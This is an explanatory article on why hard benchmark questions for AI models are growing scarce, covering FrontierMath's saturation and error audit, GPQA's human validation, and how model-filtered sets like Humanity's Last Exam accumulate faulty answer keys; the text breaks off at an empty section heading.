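# Finding hard test questions for AI models that outscore the experts who write them

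## What a test question needs, and why hard ones are getting scarce

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, each with a way to mark the response, that developers and outside researchers use to score AI models. For most of the field's history, experts wrote the questions and knew the answers before any model saw them. Models now outscore most of those experts on many such tests. Scores can rise quickly. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, went from about 5% at its release in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

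Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the 50 problems. Each author spent some weeks on a small piece of research in their own specialty, then compressed the result into one question whose answer a computer could check, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Days after the release, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the leading model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 scored zero. That 6.3% is three problems out of 48, since two of the 50 are public samples and do not count.

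The climb was steady at first. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a write-up of several high-compute runs, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* then lists 12 corrections and 7 removals in June 2026, which left 43 problems, 41 of them private. On the revised set GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, by the figures in the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Astra score works out to 40 problems of 41. By the end of September there was nothing left to gain: LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that collects scores, lists an Epoch AI run in which GPT-6.1 Sol got 100%. (The repairs make the two ends of this series not quite comparable, because no model can earn a point on a problem with a wrong stored answer. But they touched 19 problems, and the rise is from three to all 41.)

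The last problem to be solved came from Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. According to 量子位, he said that earlier models had always looked for a numerical shortcut, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

### The parts of an item

An item is one question or task together with its means of grading. It needs a question with only one reasonable reading, grading that people can trust, and evidence that its intended test-takers find it hard.

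None of this requires an expert. At a team offsite, Epoch AI's staff ordered a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and gave AI models the instruction manual. The models had to name the step in which each part is first used. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, reports in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that top models scored around 40%. The question is clear, and grading it only requires checking whether the step number matches the answer key (the stored correct answer). The evidence is the 40% score, plus some light experiments suggesting that people can do the task in well under half an hour. Burnham concedes that these experiments are not a strong human baseline, meaning a measurement of how well, or how fast, qualified people do the same task.

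FrontierMath meets the same three requirements at far greater expense. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, asked for new, unpublished problems. Other mathematicians check each problem for correctness and ambiguity and review its difficulty rating. The answer has to be a definite object, such as a large integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression, and reviewers look for shortcuts, aiming to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%. To show that the problems were hard, the group ran six leading models on them in 2024, and none solved more than 2%.

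Grading is automatic. A model can think at length and run its own code before submitting a short Python function that returns the answer. The function has 30 seconds to run, and the model gets one point or none. This makes the test easy to repeat for every new model, but the grading ignores the reasoning. When Tier 4 came out, models had between them solved three of its problems. They received credit for all three, although 量子位 notes that the solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified.

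Some tasks have no stored answer, but a verifier can mark the responses. A verifier is a program or procedure that determines whether a response is correct without comparing it to an answer key, such as a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line.

### How hardness shows up and wears off

Difficulty is how often a given group of test-takers fails an item, so it depends on the group as much as on the item. People find the furniture question easy, but models mostly fail it. The reverse is now true of FrontierMath. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said he had no idea how to solve some early problems from outside his own area. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of a tier that Epoch AI added later because the earlier tiers had become too easy.

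A test is saturated when the best models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is now saturated. In OpenAI's comparison, six models from three companies all scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on it. The same six scored between 19.1% and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, so buyers and researchers can still use it to compare them. A test's headroom is the gap between the best current score and the best possible one, which is about 42 points on Terminal-Bench and 4 on GPQA Diamond.

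Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. As Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a contaminated model can reproduce a solution instead of deriving it. OpenAI found a possible case in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were old enough that models could have read about them. OpenAI therefore built a second version using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. These drops are consistent with contamination but do not prove it, since the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit.

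GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known the preprint existed. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* calls this analysis preliminary. If it is right, the problem was considerably easier than intended, even though it was new and its answer had not leaked.

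The usual protection is a held-out set, a group of items that the test's owner keeps secret from model developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. If access had inflated the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of those and 55% of the held-out ones, though with so few problems the difference is not statistically significant. A held-out set guards only against leaks, and Tier 4 ended because models became good enough to solve the problems honestly.

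### The familiar recipe

Most of the tests that have become too easy for models followed a recipe that Burnham described in May 2026. It had four elements: the tasks were text only, they took an expert at most several hours, the output was easy to grade, and human experts did better than models. Burnham calls this recipe obsolete and advises test-builders to give up at least one element. The table lists his examples for each element and the sections below that cover tests of that kind.

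| Element given up | What a test can then ask for | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching furniture parts to the steps of a manual | Paid work as test material (in part) |
| Short tasks | A C compiler as good as the common ones; a long run of card games | Difficulty from length, scale and messiness |
| Easy grading | A data analysis fit to publish; an entry in a short-story contest | Paid work as test material |
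| Experts do better than models | A solution to an open mathematical problem; a faster numerical program | Problems that nobody has solved; Tasks scored by an objective function |

Using annual competitions or results that are not yet public keeps most of the old method and depends on a supply of new questions. Having models write the questions removes the need for a human author.

Burnham is optimistic about all four directions, which he considers far from saturated. He writes that the tradeoff is "just" that such tests take more time and money. Picture-based tests may need less of both, since he thinks one person having fun for a week can still make an interesting one. But new questions made by dropping an element of the recipe may not stay hard for long. Burnham suggested that ARC-AGI, a family of abstract puzzles and games, arguably belonged among the promising picture-based tests, and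 four months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3.

### What "running out" can mean

The complaint that hard test questions are getting scarce usually covers two problems, and Skuse describes both in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Hard questions with "clean, simple answers" are getting more difficult to come up with, and a new test is less and less likely to last a year. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace the pattern in mathematics from grade-school word problems in 2021 through competition and olympiad problems to FrontierMath in 2024. Each generation of tests needed more specialised authors and more checking, and models saturated it faster.

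The same paper offers a much stricter meaning. It defines a "post-comprehension regime" as the situation in which current methods of benchmarking can no longer measure any significant improvement in the best language models. In that regime at least one of four conditions holds:

- People cannot reliably write frontier questions, that is, questions hard enough to test the best models.
- Correct answers are unavailable. Even if a model proposes a reference answer, people cannot practically check it.
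- People cannot feasibly judge an answer as a whole.
- Labels of difficulty lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a real challenge from an ambiguous or ill-posed question.

These do not always occur together, and the evidence for them is uneven. People can evidently still write questions that the best models fail, provided nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presented 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the best of five models solved 3% of them within the budget. The questions that have become scarce are those that the author can answer and the model cannot.

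It is also possible to check answers without an answer key, at least in mathematics. The Erdős test requires proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. Marro and colleagues argue that such tools reduce the problem but don't remove it, because someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. The Erdős test provides a small example. Epoch AI had an AI translate 18 of the 68 statements into Lean. The translations passed a first review, but Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and were still looking for people who are.

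The paper uses a 50-page proof to illustrate the difficulty of judging whole answers. People may be unable to confirm every page, but they can often rule on one disputed step. The paper therefore proposes having models write the questions and challenge one another's answers, with people settling only the narrow disputes.

The last condition is the one most likely to become a problem without the test-builder noticing. Suppose a test has 100 items and 5 of them have wrong answer keys. A weak model that solves 2 items fails 98, and only about one in twenty of those failures is due to a wrong key. A model that solves every sound item fails 5, all because of wrong keys. So as a test nears saturation, the items that still look hard are increasingly likely to be broken, and the model may already outscore the experts best placed to check them.

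All four conditions concern what people cannot do. A weaker claim is that people can still do these things, but that doing them has become expensive. That alone can be a serious problem. If a test costs twice as much to write and stays hard for half as long, each month of useful measurement costs four times as much. But if the weaker claim is right, spending more still buys more measurement, which may not be true under the stricter claim.

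Marro and colleagues write in their introduction that people can already no longer reliably produce verified, challenging questions. In their abstract, they more cautiously say this will happen if models keep improving. The figures they cite, such as GPT-5.2 Pro's 31.3% on Tier 4 in December 2025, fit the weaker claim better. They show a test quickly becoming less useful, but mathematicians had written its problems and knew the answers. The perfect score of September 2026 doesn't settle the matter either, since the authors had worked for weeks and might do better with a year. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski, also describes how AI can counter the problem by speeding up the building of tests. Better evidence for the stronger claim would be experts who get ample time and money and still cannot write a question that they can answer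 and the best models cannot.

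## Whether experts can write questions harder than they can solve

One argument that experts cannot write questions harder than they can solve is that a valid question needs an author who knows the stored answer is right, and nobody can know that without being able to solve the question. Once a model is better than everyone available to write questions, their questions would therefore no longer help to measure it. If the argument is right, the shortage of hard questions is a logical limit that more money can't remove.

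Experts may be able to write questions harder than they can solve, because a person can know an answer without being able to work it out. A crossword setter, for example, starts from the word and writes the clue afterwards, and may be hopeless at other people's crosswords. Test-builders also have several ways to know an answer without having to solve the question.

### Choosing the answer first

An author can make a question harder to solve than to write by using a planted answer, which means picking the answer first and building the question around it. For example, the author can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051, then ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The author does one multiplication, while a solver who tries the prime numbers in order fails 22 times before reaching 83. The same method works in calculus. Differentiating x² sin x takes one line and gives 2x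 sin x + x² cos x. A student who sees only the second expression, and has to find a function with that derivative, must either use a longer method or recognize the pattern.

An author who plants the answer, by choosing it first and building the question from it, can be certain of it with almost no work, and there is no obvious limit to how hard the question can be. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. An author can therefore know the answer to a question that no person or model can solve, which is enough to refute the argument, as it stands, that experts can't write questions harder than they can solve.

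A question that is easier to write than to solve doesn't necessarily make a good test. If it asks for the factors of a product of two 300-digit primes, every model scores zero. If the primes are small, any model that can run code, as models can on FrontierMath, finishes in a fraction of a second. For sizes in between, the score mostly reflects how much computing the solver uses on known methods. Planted difficulty is often computational in this way, because steps that are easy to do but laborious to reverse tend to be calculations.

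Problems that require a numerical answer also tend to test calculation more than creativity, even when nobody intends it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by someone who has helped select competition problems, describes this in the AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers. Anyone who has seen enough similar problems can almost always see the main idea at once, and the hard part is calculating correctly in the roughly 12 minutes available for each. The post's author sees no clear reason in theory why problems with numerical answers can't require real creativity, but found such problems surprisingly hard to write and heard the same from other problem-writers.

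Even an author who is certain of the answer may miss a shortcut that the solver finds. The next perfect square above 8,051 is 8,100, or 90², and the difference is 49, or 7². So 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The solver needs one subtraction instead of the 23 divisions the question seemed to require. The trick works well whenever the two factors are close together, but an author who picked 83 and 97 at random would have no reason to notice it.

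### More time and more people

Authors can also spend longer on a question than the test-taker does. Mathematicians spent weeks on each FrontierMath Tier 4 problem, and Epoch AI estimates that other experts can need weeks to solve one. These authors can solve their own problems, but not as fast as the test requires. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, in which experts can write questions they couldn't solve in an afternoon but not questions they couldn't solve at all.

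How much this helps depends on what a model can do within its limit. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI makes a model submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (chunks of text that are, on average, a little shorter than an English word), counting both what it reads and what it writes. That is about half a million words, or several novels, so the limit restricts a model much less than a single afternoon would restrict a person.

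The test-taker also starts with information that the author had to discover. A test problem has a definite answer, and the FrontierMath prompt includes the answer's type. Someone doing original research doesn't know at first whether the work will produce a neat result, and presumably spends some of those weeks finding out. Published work can also help the test-taker. A 2011 preprint apparently let GPT-5.4 Pro skip much of the intended work on one Tier 4 problem, which was within the rules because Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath.

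Several specialists can also pool their knowledge to write a question that none of them could answer alone. A number theorist, a probabilist and a geometer might each contribute one step. This works very well against people. Burnham points out on Epoch AI's podcast that GPQA's reviewers tried one another's questions, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard for the physicists. But a model isn't limited to one field the way a physicist is. If it can do each step, combining them may add much less difficulty for the model than for humans.

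Pooling also allows mistakes between steps, because each specialist can vouch for one step but perhaps nobody can vouch for how the steps fit together. Suppose one step produces an entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An information theorist would normally calculate it with base-2 logarithms and a physicist with natural logarithms, so their results would differ by a factor of about 0.69 even though neither made an error. Even without such mismatches, the risk of a mistake grows with each specialist added. If each of three specialists has a 95% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are right is 86%.

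### Checking instead of solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a question might give a hundred large numbers and ask for a selection that adds up to a particular total. There are about 10³⁰ possible selections, but checking one only requires adding up its numbers. The author needs a reliable verifier but doesn't need to know any answer, so the argument's opening claim fails here too. With such a verifier, an author can build tests from unsolved problems.

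Each contributor to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved research problems, writes a program to verify solutions. Burnham says the bottleneck is thinking of problems that are unsolved, reasonably interesting and checkable by program, and he doesn't think AI systems are good at finding them. Proofs are a partial exception, since Lean can check them once people have confirmed that the formal statement is correct.

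A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because the question may be impossible. If no selection of the hundred numbers adds up to the total, every model will fail regardless of its ability. The author can rule this out by choosing some of the numbers first and using their sum as the total.

### Knowing that the question is sound

So the original argument fails, but a stronger one doesn't assume that authors can solve their own questions. Besides knowing that the answer is right, the author has to know that the question is unambiguous, that it has no second answer, and that a solver can't guess the answer. None of the methods above guarantees all of this.

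An author who writes a question by starting from its answer can be sure that the answer is correct but still miss other correct answers. For example, an author might multiply 81 by 99 to get 8,019, then ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 with that product. The numbers 27 and 297 also work, but a grader that accepts only 81 and 99 will mark them wrong. Starting from two primes, such as 83 and 97, avoids the problem. To see why, the author needs to know the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, which the multiplication alone doesn't show. That theorem was proved long ago, but for a question drawn from last month's research, there may be no theorem that guarantees a single answer.

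An author can know that an answer is right by knowing one fact. Ruling out a second right answer requires knowing something about every other possible answer, and ruling out a lucky guess requires knowing something about every solver, including models that don't exist yet. Authors at the edge of their field are most likely to be wrong about these last two. A verifier solves the problem of second answers because it accepts any correct one, such as 27 × 297 or 81 × 99 when the question asks for two factors of 8019. It doesn't fix an ambiguous question, and it may have bugs.

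Stanford AI Lab researchers sort flawed questions into three kinds: those with ambiguous wording, those with a wrong answer key, and those that the software grades badly, for instance by rejecting "$4.00" because the key contains "4". A careful author can catch grading problems without help. Ambiguity is much harder to catch because the author already knows what the question is supposed to mean. The obvious remedy is to have other experts attempt the questions.

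### How GPQA tested its questions on people

GPQA, from late 2023, is a well-documented case of this. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions. Other people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field then tried them, as did skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes identified in retrospect, and the outsiders got 34%.

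Random guessing would score 25%, so if people guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. The web helped the outsiders very little, as the test's builders intended (the name stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A").

The 65% is more awkward, because it means a qualified person disagreed with the key on about a third of the answers. Sometimes the key will have been wrong and sometimes the validator, and we can't tell which from the score. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most people now use, addresses this by keeping only questions that the expert validators could confirm and most of the outsiders got wrong. Normally both experts had to answer correctly, but some questions that the first expert missed stayed in because that expert later recognised the mistake.

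Diamond is usually described as the hardest part of GPQA, which is fair for outsiders, but its selection rule removes the questions that were hardest for experts along with the broken ones. The rule drops any question that the experts could not confirm, and a validator cannot distinguish a question that only its author can answer from one with a wrong key. Requiring agreement therefore makes the keys more reliable but the set less difficult for experts.

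Even with that limit, and at a cost that was high for its time, the test worked well. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the test came out. Burnham thinks Diamond was only really saturated two years later, in the winter of 2025, and by September 2026 the leading models all scored above 92%. The GPQA paper reports about 81% for expert validators on Diamond; the experts' 65% is for all 448 questions. The 81% is still an imperfect human baseline, because the selection for Diamond favoured questions that experts had got right.

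### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath was meant to contain problems that hardly anyone could solve, and filtering this way would have removed them. It relied instead on reviewers to check each problem and on second reviews of random samples. The Decoder reported error rates of around 5% in those samples, about the same as in other major machine-learning datasets. Epoch AI planned to expand the expert review and pay larger bounties for reported errors.

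The real rate was far higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, after people had reviewed the flags, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

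| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", and the changelog gives only counts. An earlier second review of 35 problems gives some idea of the kinds of error involved. It found two wrong answers, six missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. An assumption is missing if, for example, a question asks about networks in general but its author derived the answer, correctly, only for connected ones.

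Small errors matter a great deal here because of how answers are graded. A wrong constant often does no harm to a research paper, since its readers want the method. But a FrontierMath answer may be a single large integer, and if the question's author counts one case twice, a model's correct answer will be marked wrong.

In the audit, AI flagged possible errors and people ruled on them. Re-solving a Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks, whereas checking a complaint about one particular step should take far less time. This presumably made it practical to go through all 350 problems instead of a sample. The models did not settle everything. People ended up with 147 flawed problems, whereas a third of the total would be about 117, so either the review kept finding errors after the May notice or the final count includes some milder ones. The method also needs models that can follow the mathematics,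 which they could hardly do when FrontierMath came out in 2024.

FrontierMath looks bad next to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), which reports an estimate, based on thousands of benchmarks, that 5% could have serious flaws. Some of that gap probably reflects how hard anyone has looked. (Humanity's Last Exam, another large set of expert-written questions, has had similar trouble.)

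All the models scored higher on the corrected problems, but their ranking stayed much the same. This is expected, since every model that solves a problem with a wrong answer key loses the same point. Claude Fable 5, from the AI company Anthropic, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The absolute scores from before the audit had been misleading, perhaps badly. If every error had made the stored answer impossible to reach, a perfect solver would have scored about 57% on the old Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50%, so the best models may have been failing as few as an eighth of the sound problems, rather than the half that the score suggested.

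Surprisingly, flaws were no more common in Tier 4, which is research-level, than in Tiers 1–3, which start at undergraduate level. But Epoch AI had to remove a larger share of the flawed problems in Tier 4, 7 of 19 compared with 5 of 128 in the lower tiers. This may be because authors make ordinary mistakes at every level, but repairing a research-level problem can mean redoing the research. There may be simpler explanations, such as authors not having time for a rewrite, and 19 problems is a small sample.

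Overall, 92% of the flawed problems were kept after a correction, so most authors seem to have had a workable question and got a detail wrong. Experts can evidently write questions at the limit of what they can solve, but they are much worse at confirming that the questions and answers are correct, and the colleagues who might check them are working at the same limit. Strong evidence that the revised Tier 4 answer keys are right came only when GPT-6 Astra matched 40 of the 41 that counted, because a model and an author rarely arrive at the same large integer by accident. By then, the test had no room left to measure further improvement. The agreement is also not fully independent evidence, since AI had helped to find the errors.

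## Keeping only the questions that models fail

Filtering against models means trying each draft question on current models and keeping only the ones they get wrong. A correct answer is also marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so this method keeps questions with faulty answer keys along with the hard ones. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, illustrates both effects well because several groups have rechecked its answers since it came out in January 2025.

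### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, partly for prize money. Each contributor submitted a question, its answer and a worked solution, and the submission site sent several models the question without the answer or solution. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors list the models as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without a picture. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

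Reviewers with a graduate degree in the subject then gave each surviving question one to three reviews, mainly to help the author refine it. In a second round, the organisers and trained reviewers chose which questions to accept. Nobody was required to solve the question in either round. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, includes guidelines that excused reviewers from checking a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

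The site logged more than 70,000 attempts, which could include several versions of the same question. About 13,000 attempts beat the models, and review reduced these to 6,000 candidates. The organisers took the 2,500 public questions and a private held-out set from these candidates. The first public version had 3,000 questions, according to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*. After the release, the organisers paid for reports of errors and removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web.

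### What authors did when the models kept answering

A mathematician at the University of Manchester, writing as cesaregardito in *Humanity's last exam*, began with group theory questions that a good undergraduate could solve, and the models solved them too. He then took questions from his master's notes. The weaker models failed most of these, but o1 answered them. Finally, he tried his doctoral subject, modular representation theory. The models still answered many of the questions, but they failed some calculations based on obscure theorems.

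He then went back to better-known material and tried Galois theory, which he expected to be difficult for models because the answers can be large numbers and similar questions can have very different answers. None of those questions passed the filter. He thinks this is because the models had seen plenty of Galois theory in training but very little of his own specialty. He also says the doctoral questions were less common than the master's ones, but not necessarily harder.

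In *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, published on Economist Writing Every Day, an economist describes questions that were ruled out because one model got them right, though several others got them wrong. Deliberately tricky regression tables no longer stumped the models. His son suggested hyperfactorials (the hyperfactorial of 4 is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × 4⁴, or 27,648), and every model failed on some fairly small ones. The human reviewers rejected the question as too simple, because the rules excluded plain calculations even when all the models failed them.

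These are only two accounts, both from people who eventually succeeded, but they suggest that the filter favoured rare knowledge over difficult reasoning. The rules allowed this by accepting "highly specific topics" such as trivia and local customs, and one published sample question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. A specialist may find that easy, and a question like this can stop being hard for a model once the model has read the right paper.

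### How the filter collects mistakes

Suppose authors write 1,000 draft questions and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. If models solve 90% of the 950 sound drafts, the filter removes 855 of them and leaves 95. It removes none of the faulty ones, because a model that gives the right answer doesn't match the key. Of the 145 drafts left, 50 are faulty, or 34%. If better models solve 98% of the sound drafts, only 19 sound ones are left and the faulty share rises to 72%.

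| Sound drafts that models solve | Sound drafts left | Faulty drafts left | Faulty share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The question writers are equally careful in every row, and only the models improve. A method that worked tolerably in 2024 could therefore produce mostly broken questions with 2026 models.

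The calculation assumes that nobody checks the questions that models fail and that models never match a wrong answer key. The second assumption is too pessimistic, since a model can make the same mistake as the question's author, especially if both learned it from the same textbook. If models matched a third of the wrong keys, the 34% would fall to 26%. The 5% is also only illustrative. Applied to the real funnel, it would mean that 3,500 of the 13,000 attempts that models failed, or 27%, were faulty before any person checked them.

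*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives the general formula πc/f for the faulty share of the survivors. Here π is the faulty share of the drafts, c is the fraction of faulty drafts that survive, and f is the fraction of all drafts that survive. In the example, π is 0.05, c is 1 and f is 0.145. The filter raises the faulty share whenever faulty drafts survive more often than the average draft (c > f).

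Guo also measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 kinds of object. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation photos from scratch. By that relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the photos that one older classifier gets wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in the main group get wrong.

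Putting these figures into the formula gives a c of only about 0.2 for the strictest filter. For about four-fifths of the wrong labels, at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong answer, presumably because they had learned from labels with similar mistakes. Even so, the faulty share rose more than fivefold. Only 11% of the surviving photos were the kind such a filter is meant to find, with a correct label and a single object that no classifier could name. The formula also applies to exam questions, although these percentages, which come from photographs, don't carry over.

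### Rechecking Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers ran their own audits before release. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with the kinds of problem this exposed, and repeated the audit on another 200. They reported a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

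FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, got a much higher figure in 2025. After noticing errors while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions, it used human experts and AI analysis to check the text-only ones. Published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of them, plus or minus 3.7 points. FutureHouse blamed the way the exam rewarded question writers for beating the models. It also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*.

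In reply, the organisers commissioned another review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18% of them. They argue that these questions need several reviewers and a chance for the question's author to respond, because one reviewer may know of a decades-old paper that the others missed. Their figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if they had counted every question that any one expert disputed. They add that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, and that some answers come from an author's own experiments and don't appear in the literature.

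The point about several reviewers is good and explains most of the gap. The point about unpublished experiments is less reassuring. An author may well know something from the laboratory that has not been published, but then nobody else can confirm the answer key, and a model that answers from the published evidence is marked wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, while several models made eight attempts at each question to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. In-house experts then made the decision. Two independent teams proposed corrections for faulty questions that looked repairable. In total, 668 questions were sound as released, 1,143 needed a correction, and the experts could not settle the other 689.

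| Check | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, before release | Sample of the whole exam | Expert disagreement after discussion | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Organisers, in reply | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement among several reviewers | 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any correction, even to the worked solution | 46%, plus 28% unsettled |

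The 46% overstates the problem because it counts bad worked solutions, which don't affect anyone's score. The scores in the same paper give a rough estimate of how many corrections mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed and 10 points on the whole text-only exam, which is consistent with the changed questions making up 26% of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models with full results, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a repairable fault that could make a model lose the point, not counting any faults in the unsettled questions.

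One of the repaired questions concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft the text and the main model accept or reject each word. The question was how often the main model would accept the drafts if both models were the same. In theory the acceptance rate is exactly 1, but the answer key gave a rate below 1 because of tiny rounding differences between the chips' calculations. A model that answered from the theory would have been marked wrong, making the question more likely to be included in the exam.

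That seems to have happened often. On the questions with repairable faults, the seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the corrections and between 43% and 52% afterwards. Each model did better on the repaired questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. Many of these questions were evidently not especially hard and had passed the filter because of the mistake. The models' attempts also fed into the repairs, which may have biased some corrected answers towards those that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions. The scores before the corrections also show that models do sometimes match a faulty key.

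### Models inside and outside the filter

A filtered test is also unfair to the models used to filter it. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 sound drafts, and the author keeps only the 400 that A fails, so A scores zero. If B's successes are independent of A's, B still scores 60%, although the two models are equally good. If B solves exactly the same questions as A, it also scores zero. The overlap between real models is somewhere between these extremes, and the filtered score alone isn't enough to determine it.

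*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested a filter with a different purpose, which was to remove questions that a model could answer from the options alone. It started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from a state examination for judges. On the 8,128 questions left after filtering, the filtering model scored 20.4% with the question hidden, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% under the same conditions, so the filter had left many questions that another model could guess.

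The effect is harder to see in Humanity's Last Exam. On the final 2,500 questions, the four main filter models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). They scored above zero mainly because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. The organisers warn against reading much into small differences between such low scores. DeepSeek R1, which was not in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, hardly more than o1. Using several models as the filter probably helped, since a question that all of them failed was less likely to depend on one model's particular weakness.

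Scores rose quickly with later models. McKenna (2025) reported in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* that deep research, an agent that can browse the web, reached that score within weeks of the exam's release. In July 2025 xAI announced a score of 44.4% for Grok 4. The exam's developers had predicted that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of question-by-question results, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 45.7% and a system combining several models at 52.2%, but it covers only 1,792 of the questions and many results are missing. In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 40.4% on the original text-only questions and 48.2% after the corrections.

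Those models are well behind the best of December 2026, so their scores are mostly useful as history. Faulty questions also put a ceiling on scores in the original exam. If a quarter of the text-only questions have faults that lose a model the point, a model that answered all the others correctly would score about 75%, plus any points it gained by matching wrong answers in the key. The organisers expect models to reach such a ceiling eventually, and plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when they do.

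### What review can repair

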